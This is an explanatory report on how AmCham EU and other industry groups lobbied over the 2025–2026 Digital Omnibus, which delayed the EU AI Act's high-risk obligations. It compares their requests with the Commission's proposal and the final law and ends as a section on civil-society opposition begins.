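# AmCham EU and the delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules in the 2025 Digital Omnibus

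## What the Commission proposed to delay, and who AmCham EU is

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and the heaviest, for "high-risk" AI systems, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone the high-risk duties and loosen several other parts of the Act. The proposal is formally called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus for short (in Brussels, an omnibus is a single bill that amends several existing laws). The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, amended and passed it. The new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

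The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) was one of many business groups that lobbied on the bill. It welcomed the delay and asked for further changes.

### AmCham EU

AmCham EU speaks in Brussels for US companies that do business in Europe. Its forerunner, the Common Market Panel of the American chamber in Belgium, first met in 1962 to open a channel between American companies and the new European institutions, according to AmCham EU's own history. AmCham EU had a record 169 member companies at the end of 2025, 14 of them new that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most members are large American companies, and some are law firms or public affairs consultancies. Non-US corporations can make up at most 10% of the total, according to AmCham EU's *Join us* page for prospective members.

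Technology companies are prominent in AmCham EU, but it is not a technology association. An executive from Boeing chaired it in 2026. AmCham EU's *Leadership update* (2025) lists people from Dow, Johnson & Johnson, Microsoft and Bristol Myers Squibb in committee posts, and its *Leadership update* (2026) lists people from Salesforce, Amgen and IBM, among others. This mix matters because the high-risk rules apply to both software companies and medical device makers, but from different dates.

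Members form AmCham EU's official positions in committees, working groups and task forces, and a Board of Directors guides the organisation. The committee closest to AI is the Digital Economy Committee. Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft took over as its chair from Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM in early 2025, and a year later the members confirmed Rachele Ciavarella of Salesforce as vice-chair. People from companies that sell AI have therefore held the committee's top posts, though this does not show how much any one company shaped AmCham EU's AI papers.

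AmCham EU is also listed in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations publicly declare their budgets (number 5265780509-97, printed on AmCham EU's *Summary Note* (2024)). It declared spending of €1.5 million a year as of 11 May 2026, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by LobbyControl, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying. The same report lists larger declared budgets for the US Chamber of Commerce, a separate body (€3 million), the employers' federation BusinessEurope (at least €6 million) and Microsoft (€7 million). AmCham EU's members also lobby under their own names, so its budget understates their resources. The figures are self-declared, and LobbyControl suspects that trade associations in general report only a fraction of what they spend.

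Support for a delay fits AmCham EU's general position on EU regulation. One of the six principles in its paper *Simplification* is that the EU should pause enforcement of a law while revising it, because companies would otherwise spend money complying with rules that may soon change.

### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The AI Act allows high-risk systems on the market but imposes stricter duties on them than on any other systems it permits. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. It must also run a quality management system and keep monitoring the product after sale. Deployers (the organisations that use the system) have lighter duties.

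An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and biometrics. A stand-alone system for one of those uses, such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, is normally high-risk. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and here the AI is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, for instance a medical device that uses AI to read scans and needs outside certification under the EU's medical device rules. The AI Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which covers medical devices. For products in Section B, such as civil aircraft, the same requirements come through the sector's own law. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

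Companies had reason to want harmonised standards before those dates because the Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy without specifying what to measure. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that fill in this detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A company can still comply without them, but it has to interpret the requirements itself and risk a regulator reading them differently.

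Some EU product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it has followed harmonised standards for that product. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission adopts in their place, covering all of the Act's high-risk requirements. If neither exists, the manufacturer has to go to a notified body, an officially designated inspection organisation. A similar rule applies to biometric systems.

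The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains the delay by citing a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools, and member states' slow progress in naming their supervisory authorities and inspection bodies (known as notified bodies). Civil-society groups disputed how far this justified a postponement.

Maria Niestadt of the European Parliament's research service reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Commission estimated the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission expected a larger saving, €222.75 million, from dropping a general duty to train staff in AI.

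### How the delay would have worked

The Commission did not simply propose new dates. It tied the start of the high-risk duties to a decision of its own, in the following steps:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines.
2. The duties would start 6 months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems.
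3. If no decision came, or if it came too late to make a difference, the duties would start anyway on a longstop date: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Duties for Annex III systems would start six months after the Commission's decision or on 2 December 2027, whichever came first. If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 October 2026, Annex III duties would have applied from 1 April 2027 and Annex I duties from 1 October 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected the Annex III start date, because 2 December 2027 would have come first. The longest possible delay was 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

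The article that set up the trigger did not define "adequate" or make harmonised standards a condition. Read literally, it would have let the Commission start the countdown to the rules applying based on guidelines alone. A company could know the last possible date, but might get only six months' notice of the actual one.

This was a stop-the-clock measure, which postponed the duties without changing them. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so the delay has the lasting effect of exempting more systems. The European Commission also wanted to clarify that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so that a company that had lawfully sold one unit before the start date could keep selling identical ones. Systems meant for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030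 in any case.

### The rest of the proposal

The bill contained a good deal besides the delay. Its other main changes were these:

- Providers with generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would get a labelling grace period, until 2 February 2027, to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way.
- A provider that judged its Annex III system not to be high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, would no longer have to enter it in the EU database, though it would still have to document that judgement and show it to authorities on request.
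- The AI Office, a part of the Commission, would become the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.
- The duty of companies to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff would become a duty of the Commission and member states to encourage it.
- Providers and deployers of any AI system could, under safeguards, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health in order to find and correct bias.
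- Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would get the simpler documentation and lower maximum fines that smaller firms already had.
- Commission guidance would replace a planned binding template for monitoring products after sale.
- Inspection bodies could apply once, under a single procedure, for approval under both the AI Act and the relevant product law.
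- Companies would get more room to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and the AI Office could run an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised environment for trying out new systems.

The AI Office's larger role had the most obvious appeal for big model developers. The European Commission argued that these companies would deal with one regulator instead of several national ones. It estimated that the Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

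### From proposal to law

The bill went through quickly by EU standards, since it was of little use unless it passed before 2 August 2026.

- 13 March 2026: the Council agreed its position. It kept most of the proposal but replaced the conditional trigger with fixed dates, as Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains.
- 26 March: Parliament adopted its position, after its two lead committees had backed the same fixed dates on 18 March.
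- 7 May: negotiators for the two institutions reached a political agreement. Observers had expected it in late April, but a disagreement over Annex I held it up, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
- 16 June: Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the vote.
- 29 June: the Council gave its final approval, a date recorded in Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026).
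- 27 July: the law entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, three days after its publication.

The law firm Lewis Silkin calls the postponement of the high-risk duties the most consequential change in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final law keeps the Commission's longstop dates but drops the trigger.

| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
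| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The fixed dates guarantee companies the longest delay possible under the Commission's text, which would have let the duties start earlier if the standards were ready. The dates also stay the same if the standards are late again.

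The dispute over Annex I changed the law's title. The Commission had proposed to amend two regulations, the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation rules. The final law also amends Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery, according to the full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

### The other Digital Omnibus

On the same day as the AI Omnibus, the Commission published a separate proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. People in Brussels usually call this second proposal the Digital Omnibus, but some use that name for both. LobbyControl, for instance, describes the Digital Omnibus as a package that threatens both the AI Act and the GDPR.

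The AI Omnibus, which includes the rule on sensitive data and bias, is legally separate from the file that contains the proposed changes to the GDPR itself. Those changes did not become law in July 2026. AmCham EU published a separate position paper on each file on 11 March 2026, two days before the Council settled its position on the AI Omnibus.

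## What AmCham EU asked for, and what it got

AmCham EU asked for a delay more than four months before the Commission proposed one. A month before that request, it had asked only for a simpler law. In its *Public consultation on Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a response dated 4 June, AmCham EU complained that the AI Act risked duplicating laws such as the GDPR and that companies might have to deal with more than 130 authorities. The response did not mention a postponement.

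### July 2025: twelve months after the standards

AmCham EU asked for a delay in *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a position paper of 3 July on simplifying EU digital law. About three of its 30 pages cover AI. AmCham EU wanted the high-risk duties not to apply until 12 months after the relevant harmonised standards were published. Without standards, it argued, companies would face unclear requirements, national authorities might enforce them differently, and adapting existing systems in time would be practically impossible.

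The first two points are plausible, given how general the Act's requirements are. The third is harder to judge, because AmCham EU gave no figures for the AI Act. The paper has a box on members' compliance costs, but every example in it comes from another law. One is an estimate that audits under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, could cost a single company more than €9 million. AmCham EU also didn't explain why companies needed 12 months rather than, say, six.

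The formula had no end date. If the standards bodies had never finished, the duties would never have started.

AmCham EU made several other requests about AI in the same paper:

- **Research:** It wanted an exemption for research and development that covers commercial work as well as science. Article 2(8) of the Act already leaves out research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it is unclear how much more AmCham EU wanted to exempt.
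- **The AI Office:** It wanted the Office to take charge of the detailed rules that the Act leaves for later, because other Commission departments might issue rules without understanding the Act. The Commission later proposed something different, which was to make the Office the supervisor of certain companies.
- **Sector laws:** It wanted no new AI laws for particular sectors until the EU had finished implementing the AI Act.
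- **Medical devices:** It wanted guidance stating that device makers need to meet only those AI Act duties that go beyond the existing medical device rules.
- **Bias:** The Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to correct bias only where "strictly necessary", and they had to delete the data afterwards. AmCham EU preferred the GDPR's looser test, "necessary". It also objected to the deletion rule, since new biases can appear once a system is in use.

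### November 2025: a welcome, and a complaint about cybersecurity

AmCham EU responded to the Commission's proposals the next day in a statement, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), which has the same short title as the July paper. The group called the package "a good starting point" and listed the new high-risk timeline and the stronger AI Office as "tangible improvements".

It also wrote that in certain areas the proposal "does not go far enough". Quoted alone, the phrase could pass for a demand to cut the AI Act further. But the sentence goes on to single out cybersecurity, and all three additions that AmCham EU then requested concern cybersecurity rules:

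- common definitions, thresholds and deadlines for reporting incidents
- wider use of the principle that a company answers to the authorities of the country where it has its main establishment
- certification rules that spare companies a second audit

AmCham EU did not object to the Commission's longstop dates, or to the six months' notice that Annex III providers might get, half of what it had asked for in July. But it referred readers to its position paper for detailed recommendations, so it had not withdrawn the July requests.

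### March 2026: December 2027 and more time for transparency

AmCham EU published its position paper on the bill, *Supporting artificial intelligence uptake through the AI Omnibus* (2026), on 11 March. In a news item on 24 March, *Reducing complexity in Europe's digital rulebook* (2026), it summarised its priorities for both omnibus files and asked policymakers to support "targeted changes" to the AI Act, naming three.

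AmCham EU's first request was to move the high-risk deadline to December 2027. This was hardly controversial by then, since both the Council and Parliament's lead committees had already backed that date for Annex III systems.

AmCham EU's second request was for more time to meet transparency duties "for all AI systems". This went further than the Commission's proposal, which gave extra time only to systems already on the market. The request is worded so briefly that it is hard to tell how much further it went, but it could mean that the transparency duties should also wait until December 2027.

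The third request was to drop registration for systems that do narrow or procedural tasks "in certain sectors". Read literally, this is a narrower exemption than the one the Commission had proposed, which was not limited to particular sectors.

### April 2026: the joint statement

The most detailed requests came in the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which AmCham EU and 14 other associations signed on 10 April. The signatories welcomed the fixed dates that Parliament and the Council both wanted by then, and asked for the following:

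- a labelling grace period of 12 months instead of the Commission's six
- the same grace period for Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text (the Commission's covered only the marking duty in Article 50(2))
- the same grace period for new systems
- a return to the Commission's registration exemption
- the move of all the product laws in Section A of Annex I into Section B, which Parliament had proposed

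They also supported a ban on AI "nudification" tools, provided that it matched the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices.

The case for more labelling time resembled the case for the high-risk delay. The AI Office's guidance and a code of practice on labelling were unfinished, and the signatories warned that companies might hold back products if the duties started before these were ready. Oddly, under the Commission's text, a company that launched an image generator on 1 August 2026 would have had until February 2027 to mark its output, while one that launched on 3 August would have had to comply at once. But a company that has not yet launched can build in the marking beforehand, which is a reason to treat the two differently.

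Joint statements are compromises, so AmCham EU may not have cared equally about every line. Its own summary of 13 April, *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026), repeated the points on labelling, registration and fixed dates. It didn't mention Annex I by name and referred only to measures to "streamline overlaps with existing EU legislation".

### When the duties would have started

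AmCham EU first backed a delay lasting a set period after the standards appear, and later backed a delay until a fixed date. Which delay is longer depends on when the standards appear.

Suppose that all the relevant standards appear on 2 December 2026, or alternatively a year later. For the Commission's mechanism, suppose also that the Commission waits for the standards and adopts its decision the same day. Annex III duties would then start on these dates:

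| | Standards appear on 2 December 2026 | Standards appear on 2 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AmCham EU's formula of July 2025 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2028 |
| Commission's mechanism | 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Fixed date in the final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The assumption about the Commission matters, because an earlier decision based on guidelines alone could have brought the start forward in both columns.

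If the standards appear in December 2026, AmCham EU's July formula and the final law give the same deadline, and companies have a year to apply the standards. Each further day of delay in the standards would have postponed the deadline by a day under the formula, but it doesn't change the deadline in the law. If the standards appear only in December 2027, companies get them just as the duties start.

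By backing fixed dates, AmCham EU gave up the guarantee it had asked for in July, that companies would have the standards for a year before the rules applied. In return, companies got a date they could plan around, with no risk of the rules starting at six months' notice. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states in a recital that the Commission should have support measures ready "in due time". But recitals only explain a law, and the deadline does not depend on this one.

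The final law gives companies with Annex I systems more time than AmCham EU's July formula would have if standards had arrived in December 2026. AmCham EU did not distinguish between Annex III and Annex I, so the rules for both would have applied from December 2027. The law gives Annex I systems until 2 August 2028. The July formula would have given those companies longer only if the standards appeared after 2 August 2027.

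### Whether AmCham EU sought deeper cuts

AmCham EU asked for more than the Commission had proposed on labelling and product scope, but it did not ask for a longer delay to the high-risk rules once the proposal was out.

On the high-risk dates, AmCham EU backed making the Commission's outer limit a fixed date, which makes a six-month difference in the first column of the table above. AmCham EU's influence on this point is doubtful because the Council settled on fixed dates only two days after the group's position paper came out, though private lobbying may have started earlier.

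AmCham EU's labelling requests went well beyond the Commission's text. They would have doubled the grace period, ending it on 2 August 2027 if counted from the original start date, and extended it to a second duty and to new systems.

On registration, AmCham EU was only defending the exemption the Commission had proposed, after the lawmakers had moved away from it.

Moving products from Section A to Section B of Annex I would have been the biggest change to the Act itself. The Commission had not proposed it, and AmCham EU had not included it in its AI requests in July 2025 or in the March news item. Section A covers products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. After the move, the high-risk requirements would have applied to these products only through each sector's own law. Manufacturers would not have had to meet any until AI rules were added to that law, and those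 rules might have differed between sectors.

### The Annex I move and the "horizontal framework"

AmCham EU wrote in its March news item that "the stability of the horizontal framework should remain the priority". A horizontal law sets the same rules for every sector. Less than three weeks later, it signed a statement that "fully" supported taking a whole list of product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, which, on a plain reading, is inconsistent with that priority.

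On one reading, they do. In the same March sentence, AmCham EU asked lawmakers to avoid "duplicative or premature requirements", so by stability it may have meant that companies should face no additional duties. Its July 2025 paper had also included, among its general principles, that the EU should take sectors out of horizontal rules where sector rules cover the same ground, and had named the AI Act as one such horizontal law. The April position applies that principle to products.

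The July paper also asked the EU to hold off on sector-specific AI legislation until it had finished implementing the AI Act. Moving a product into Section B fits less well with that request, because it makes sector-specific AI rules necessary. Machinery is the only product group that lawmakers moved, and the EU's regulation requires the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery rules. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 to avoid a legal gap.

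AmCham EU has consistently opposed overlapping duties, but it has been less consistent about whether the AI Act or the sector's law should take precedence. Its March wording suggested stronger support for a single framework than its April position did.

### What the final law granted

Parliament dropped the full Annex I move during the negotiations. Its June text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced the amendments it had adopted in March and matches the final law.

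Manufacturers of other Section A products still got some relief. The Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 where AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component". For example, AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission also has to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with existing product rules. These guidelines come close to what AmCham EU had requested for medical devices, although they will cover Annex I products in general.

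AmCham EU got less on labelling and registration than the Commission had originally offered. Lawmakers cut the grace period for generative systems already on the market from six months to four, so these systems have had to mark their output since 2 December 2026. The other transparency duties, including deepfake disclosure, were not deferred, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Providers who judge their Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it, but with less information than before.

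The AI Office got the supervisory role that the Commission had proposed, extended to cases where the system and the underlying model come from different companies in the same group. The exceptions include Annex I products, critical infrastructure and some systems that banks provide. For the companies covered, this partly addresses AmCham EU's complaint about having to deal with 130 authorities.

AmCham EU does not appear to have published a reaction to the May agreement. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported the day after the agreement that business groups generally welcomed the later deadlines, but that industry associations had wanted more changes for industrial AI. AmCham EU's later work on digital policy has centred on other laws. In October 2026 it published a paper on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, in which it objected to restrictions based on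 a supplier's origin. In late November its Digital Economy Committee discussed that proposal, the Digital Omnibus and the revision of the Cybersecurity Act with members of Parliament in Strasbourg.

The table sets AmCham EU's main requests on the AI Act against the Commission's proposal and the published regulation.

| AmCham EU's request | Commission's text | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk duties start 12 months after the standards (July 2025) | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with longstop dates | Not granted: the dates do not depend on standards |
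| December 2027 for high-risk systems (March 2026); fixed dates (April 2026) | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) as the latest dates | Granted: the same dates, now fixed |
| 12-month labelling grace period (April 2026) | 6 months, to 2 February 2027 | 4 months, to 2 December 2026 |
| Grace period also for Article 50(4) (April 2026) | No | No |
| Grace period also for new systems (April 2026) | No | No |
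| Registration exemption (narrower in March 2026, full in April) | Yes | No: registration stays, with less information |
| Move Annex I Section A into Section B (April 2026) | No | Machinery only, plus a power to limit overlapping duties for other products |
| Exemption for commercial research (July 2025) | No | No, though companies can test more kinds of high-risk system in real-world conditions |
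| Central role for the AI Office in detailed rules (July 2025) | Larger role as a supervisor | Larger role as a supervisor, with exceptions |
| Looser conditions for using sensitive data against bias (July 2025) | Permission extended to more companies and systems | Permission extended, but "strictly necessary" and the deletion rule remain |

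## How AmCham EU compared with other industry groups

AmCham EU's requests were near the middle of the range among industry groups. Banks asked for little more than a fixed delay, while Meta wanted to pause the whole AI Act until at least August 2028. Most business groups wanted fixed dates to replace the Commission's conditional trigger, but they disagreed about labelling, product law and general-purpose models, the large AI models that other companies build into their own products.

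### Why business wanted fixed dates

The fullest argument against the trigger is in AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a January position paper from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks and other firms in the capital markets. AFME gave these reasons:

- Six months is very little time to apply technical guidelines and standards.
- Nobody had set a timetable for publishing them, so firms could not know when the countdown would start.
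- AFME expected the guidelines in at least two parts, and different duties might then start on different dates.
- Several governments had not yet named the authorities that would supervise companies.

The worry about staggered dates may be overstated, because the Commission's text tied the start to its own decision, not to each publication. The lack of notice is a stronger objection. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, one of the Annex III uses, may have to rewrite documentation, train staff and renegotiate supplier contracts, which is hard to schedule when the Commission could announce the date at any time.

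Technology groups also wanted fixed deadlines. CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, called the mechanism linking the deadline to standards "complex and arbitrary" in *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), and accepted the Commission's two longstop dates as fixed deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE, a federation of technology companies and national trade associations, conceded in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the link was "conceptually sound" but still wanted fixed dates. It said that industry typically needs at least 12 months to put new standards into practice. Klein, Niemeyer and colleagues (2026) of the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German research institute, also recommended fixed deadlines.

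Fixed dates gave companies the longest delay available under the Commission's text. Groups that asked for certainty were therefore also asking for the longest delay, and it is hard to tell which mattered more to them.

Business did give up the open-ended delay that some groups had wanted earlier. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a letter to the Commission from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, small technology companies asked for the rules to start no earlier than August 2027, and at least six months after all the standards, guidance and test environments were ready. By the Alliance's count, only 15 of the 45 standards needed had been published. Like AmCham EU's July 2025 formula, this request had no end date.

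An open-ended delay might have lasted well beyond December 2027, but companies would have had to keep a compliance project going without knowing when it would end. The inspection bodies they depend on would have faced the same uncertainty. BSI (2026), a certification company, warned that uncertainty about the start date could discourage investment in AI expertise, and it also wanted fixed dates as "hard backstops".

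AFME asked for both a fixed date of 2 December 2027 and a further extension if the guidelines and standards were not complete by the end of 2026. That would have brought back some of the uncertainty it complained about, since banks would not have known until then whether the fixed date would hold.

### What else the associations wanted

Apart from the delay, AFME's requests were modest. It supported the registration exemption and wanted existing financial regulators to supervise banks' use of AI. It also pointed out that a provider with a generative system already on the market would get extra time to meet the labelling rules, but a bank that built a new tool on that system after August 2026 would not. AFME wanted the bank to get the extra time too.

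CCIA Europe asked for more labelling changes than AmCham EU did. In January it requested the three changes that AmCham EU and its co-signatories requested in April. It also wanted to postpone the marking of AI-generated text until effective techniques exist, and to exempt computer code because marking could interfere with how the code works.

CCIA Europe's boldest request was to give every company the relief that the Commission had proposed for small mid-caps, which would have reduced duties and fines for even the largest companies. It argued that an AI system's risk depends on its nature and use, not its provider's size. That is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't address the usual reason for such relief, which is that small firms have fewer people to do the same paperwork. Extending the relief to all companies was not among AmCham EU's main requests.

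DIGITALEUROPE wanted the most changes to the Act itself. It proposed that the Commission put the delay in a separate bill that could be adopted quickly, so that Parliament and the Council could take longer over the rest. It noted that EU laws took about 20 months on average to negotiate between 2019 and 2024. The Commission had already split off a delay to its sustainability reporting rules in this way, proposing it in February 2025, and Parliament approved it on 3 April.

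With the delay secured, DIGITALEUROPE wanted lawmakers to consider a long list of changes, including these:

- move all Annex I products into Section B
- abolish registration for high-risk systems too, where AmCham EU wanted to exempt only systems that are not high-risk
- end regulators' access to source code
- replace the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments with the GDPR's data protection assessments
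- delete Article 82, which lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk
- make the AI Office independent of the Commission

AFME also wanted a separate bill, so that banks could adjust their plans sooner, while CCIA Europe wanted one only if negotiations stalled. DIGITALEUROPE wanted one to allow time for larger changes. Its complaint about rushed lawmaking is reasonable, but its plan would also have let companies press for deeper cuts without putting the delay at risk. AmCham EU and its co-signatories instead asked in April for a quick agreement on the whole bill.

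### Calls for a broader pause

Some of the broadest demands came before the Commission had proposed anything. On 6 June 2025, the day Poland was due to propose a stop-the-clock to EU ministers, Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that it "strongly supports the delay", without saying how long the delay should last. They cited missing guidance and unprepared authorities, but also objected to the Act's substance, in particular that its heaviest burdens fell on developers of general-purpose AI, most of them American. Four weeks later, AmCham EU based its own request for a delay on the missing standards.

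On 3 July 2025, the day AmCham EU published that request, the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked the Commission for a two-year pause. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* lists managers from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, among the signatories. They wanted the pause to cover the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. One purpose, in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, was to allow "for further simplification of the new rules".

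A two-year delay would have moved the original dates to August 2028 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for general-purpose models. AmCham EU asked for a delay to the high-risk rules only, though that delay could have lasted longer. The Commission turned down the idea the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters there would be no pause and no grace period, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. When the Commission changed its mind in November, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules but not those for general-purpose models.

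Meta was still asking for a wider pause in March 2026. Its short paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, is in the German parliament's lobby register and has no named author. But the register entry, Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2025), shows that Facebook Germany GmbH, a Meta subsidiary, sent it to Germany's federal digital ministry on 26 March.

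Meta wanted one start date, in August 2028 or later, for the high-risk rules, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models. It argued that the pause would allow a "competitiveness-driven review" of the Act. The general-purpose rules had applied since August 2025, so Meta was asking lawmakers to suspend duties already in force. It had been calling for a pause since at least June 2025, when it filed another register entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025).

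The table compares these groups' requests between January and April 2026.

| | High-risk rules | Transparency rules (Article 50) | Annex I products | General-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFME | Fixed date, with an extension if standards are late | Extra time for some new systems | No request | No pause |
| AmCham EU | Fixed dates | 12 months for marking and for deployers' disclosures | Move to Section B | No pause |
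| CCIA Europe | Fixed dates | The same 12 months, and longer for marking text | Move to Section B (from April) | No pause |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Fixed dates, in a separate bill | 12 months for Article 50(1) to (4) | Move to Section B | No pause |
| Meta | August 2028 at the earliest | August 2028 at the earliest | No request | August 2028 at the earliest |

### Who signed with AmCham EU

AmCham EU did not sign the largest joint letter on the bill, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which called for the Annex I move and a separate bill for the delay. Forty-eight associations signed it on 12 March 2026. Most are manufacturers' associations and national federations, including the engineering federation Orgalim, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and MedTech Europe.

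Fourteen associations joined AmCham EU in signing the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* on 10 April. They came mostly from software and internet services, and included CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance, DOT Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council. DIGITALEUROPE, BDI, Orgalim and AFME did not sign. Only the car makers' association ACEA signed both the March and April statements, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope signed neither.

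A group's missing signature does not prove that it disagreed. DIGITALEUROPE, BDI and Orgalim had asked for the same Annex I move in March. BusinessEurope was unhappy with the slow pace of EU simplification in general. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) quotes its representative Martynas Barysas complaining that the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

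The two statements had different priorities. The March signatories did not mention labelling, while the April signatories made three requests about it. This fits their memberships, since labelling matters most to companies that offer chatbots and image generators, and product law matters most to manufacturers. AmCham EU has both kinds of member, but its co-signatories in April were mainly technology associations.

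### The dispute over product law

The main problem for many manufacturers was finding a notified body if the standards were still missing, and a later date did not solve it. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics published the day before the April statement, reported that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. It argued that manufacturers would face the same shortage in 2027 or 2028 if lawmakers changed only the date.

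DIGITALEUROPE also argued that the two sets of rules conflict. The AI Act requires companies to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while the medical device rules accept a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. The Commission had accepted part of the case for a change, proposing in a separate health bill in December 2025 to move medical devices into Section B.

DIGITALEUROPE's cost figures are less convincing. It estimated that the overlap would cost 2.2 million manufacturers €31 billion over five years, or about €14,000 each. In its example, a company with 50 employees faces almost €600,000 in initial costs alone. Both figures can be right only if most of the 2.2 million manufacturers pay little or nothing.

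Testing and certification companies opposed the move. On 11 March, the testing association TÜV-Verband, the testing company DEKRA, TÜV AI.Lab and groups such as AlgorithmWatch signed an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026) ("No fragmentation of EU AI regulation"). They argued that separate AI rules for each sector would create more bureaucracy for companies, because standards, timetables and test procedures would differ.

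TÜV AI.Lab (2026) examined 12 EU product laws and found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them. The exception was the machinery rules, which covered only some aspects. TÜV AI.Lab concluded that removing these products from the AI Act's direct scope would in practice deregulate them. DIGITALEUROPE replied that the finding described the existing laws, and that the Commission would add AI requirements to them after the change.

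The length of the gap therefore mattered. According to DIGITALEUROPE, TIC Council, which represents certification companies, expected it to last 5 to 10 years. DIGITALEUROPE called any extra time beyond the planned delay "negligible" because the Commission could add the requirements through secondary legislation, without a full lawmaking procedure. That makes ten years seem too long, but DIGITALEUROPE gave no timetable for the work.

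DIGITALEUROPE also pointed out that certifiers profit from mandatory assessments. Manufacturers would save the fees if the assessments were not mandatory, so both sides had money at stake.

BSI also opposed the Annex I move and was more critical of the delay than other businesses. It warned that consumers would go without the Act's safeguards for longer, and said any postponement should be short and clearly defined. But certifiers acknowledged gaps in the preparations for August 2026. TIC Council's director general, Hanane Taidi, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the deadline to name their authorities, and that the system could not fully function until they named them.

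## Why civil-society groups opposed the delay, and where the two sides part

BSI could accept a short delay. The digital-rights and consumer groups that campaigned on the bill wanted none at all.

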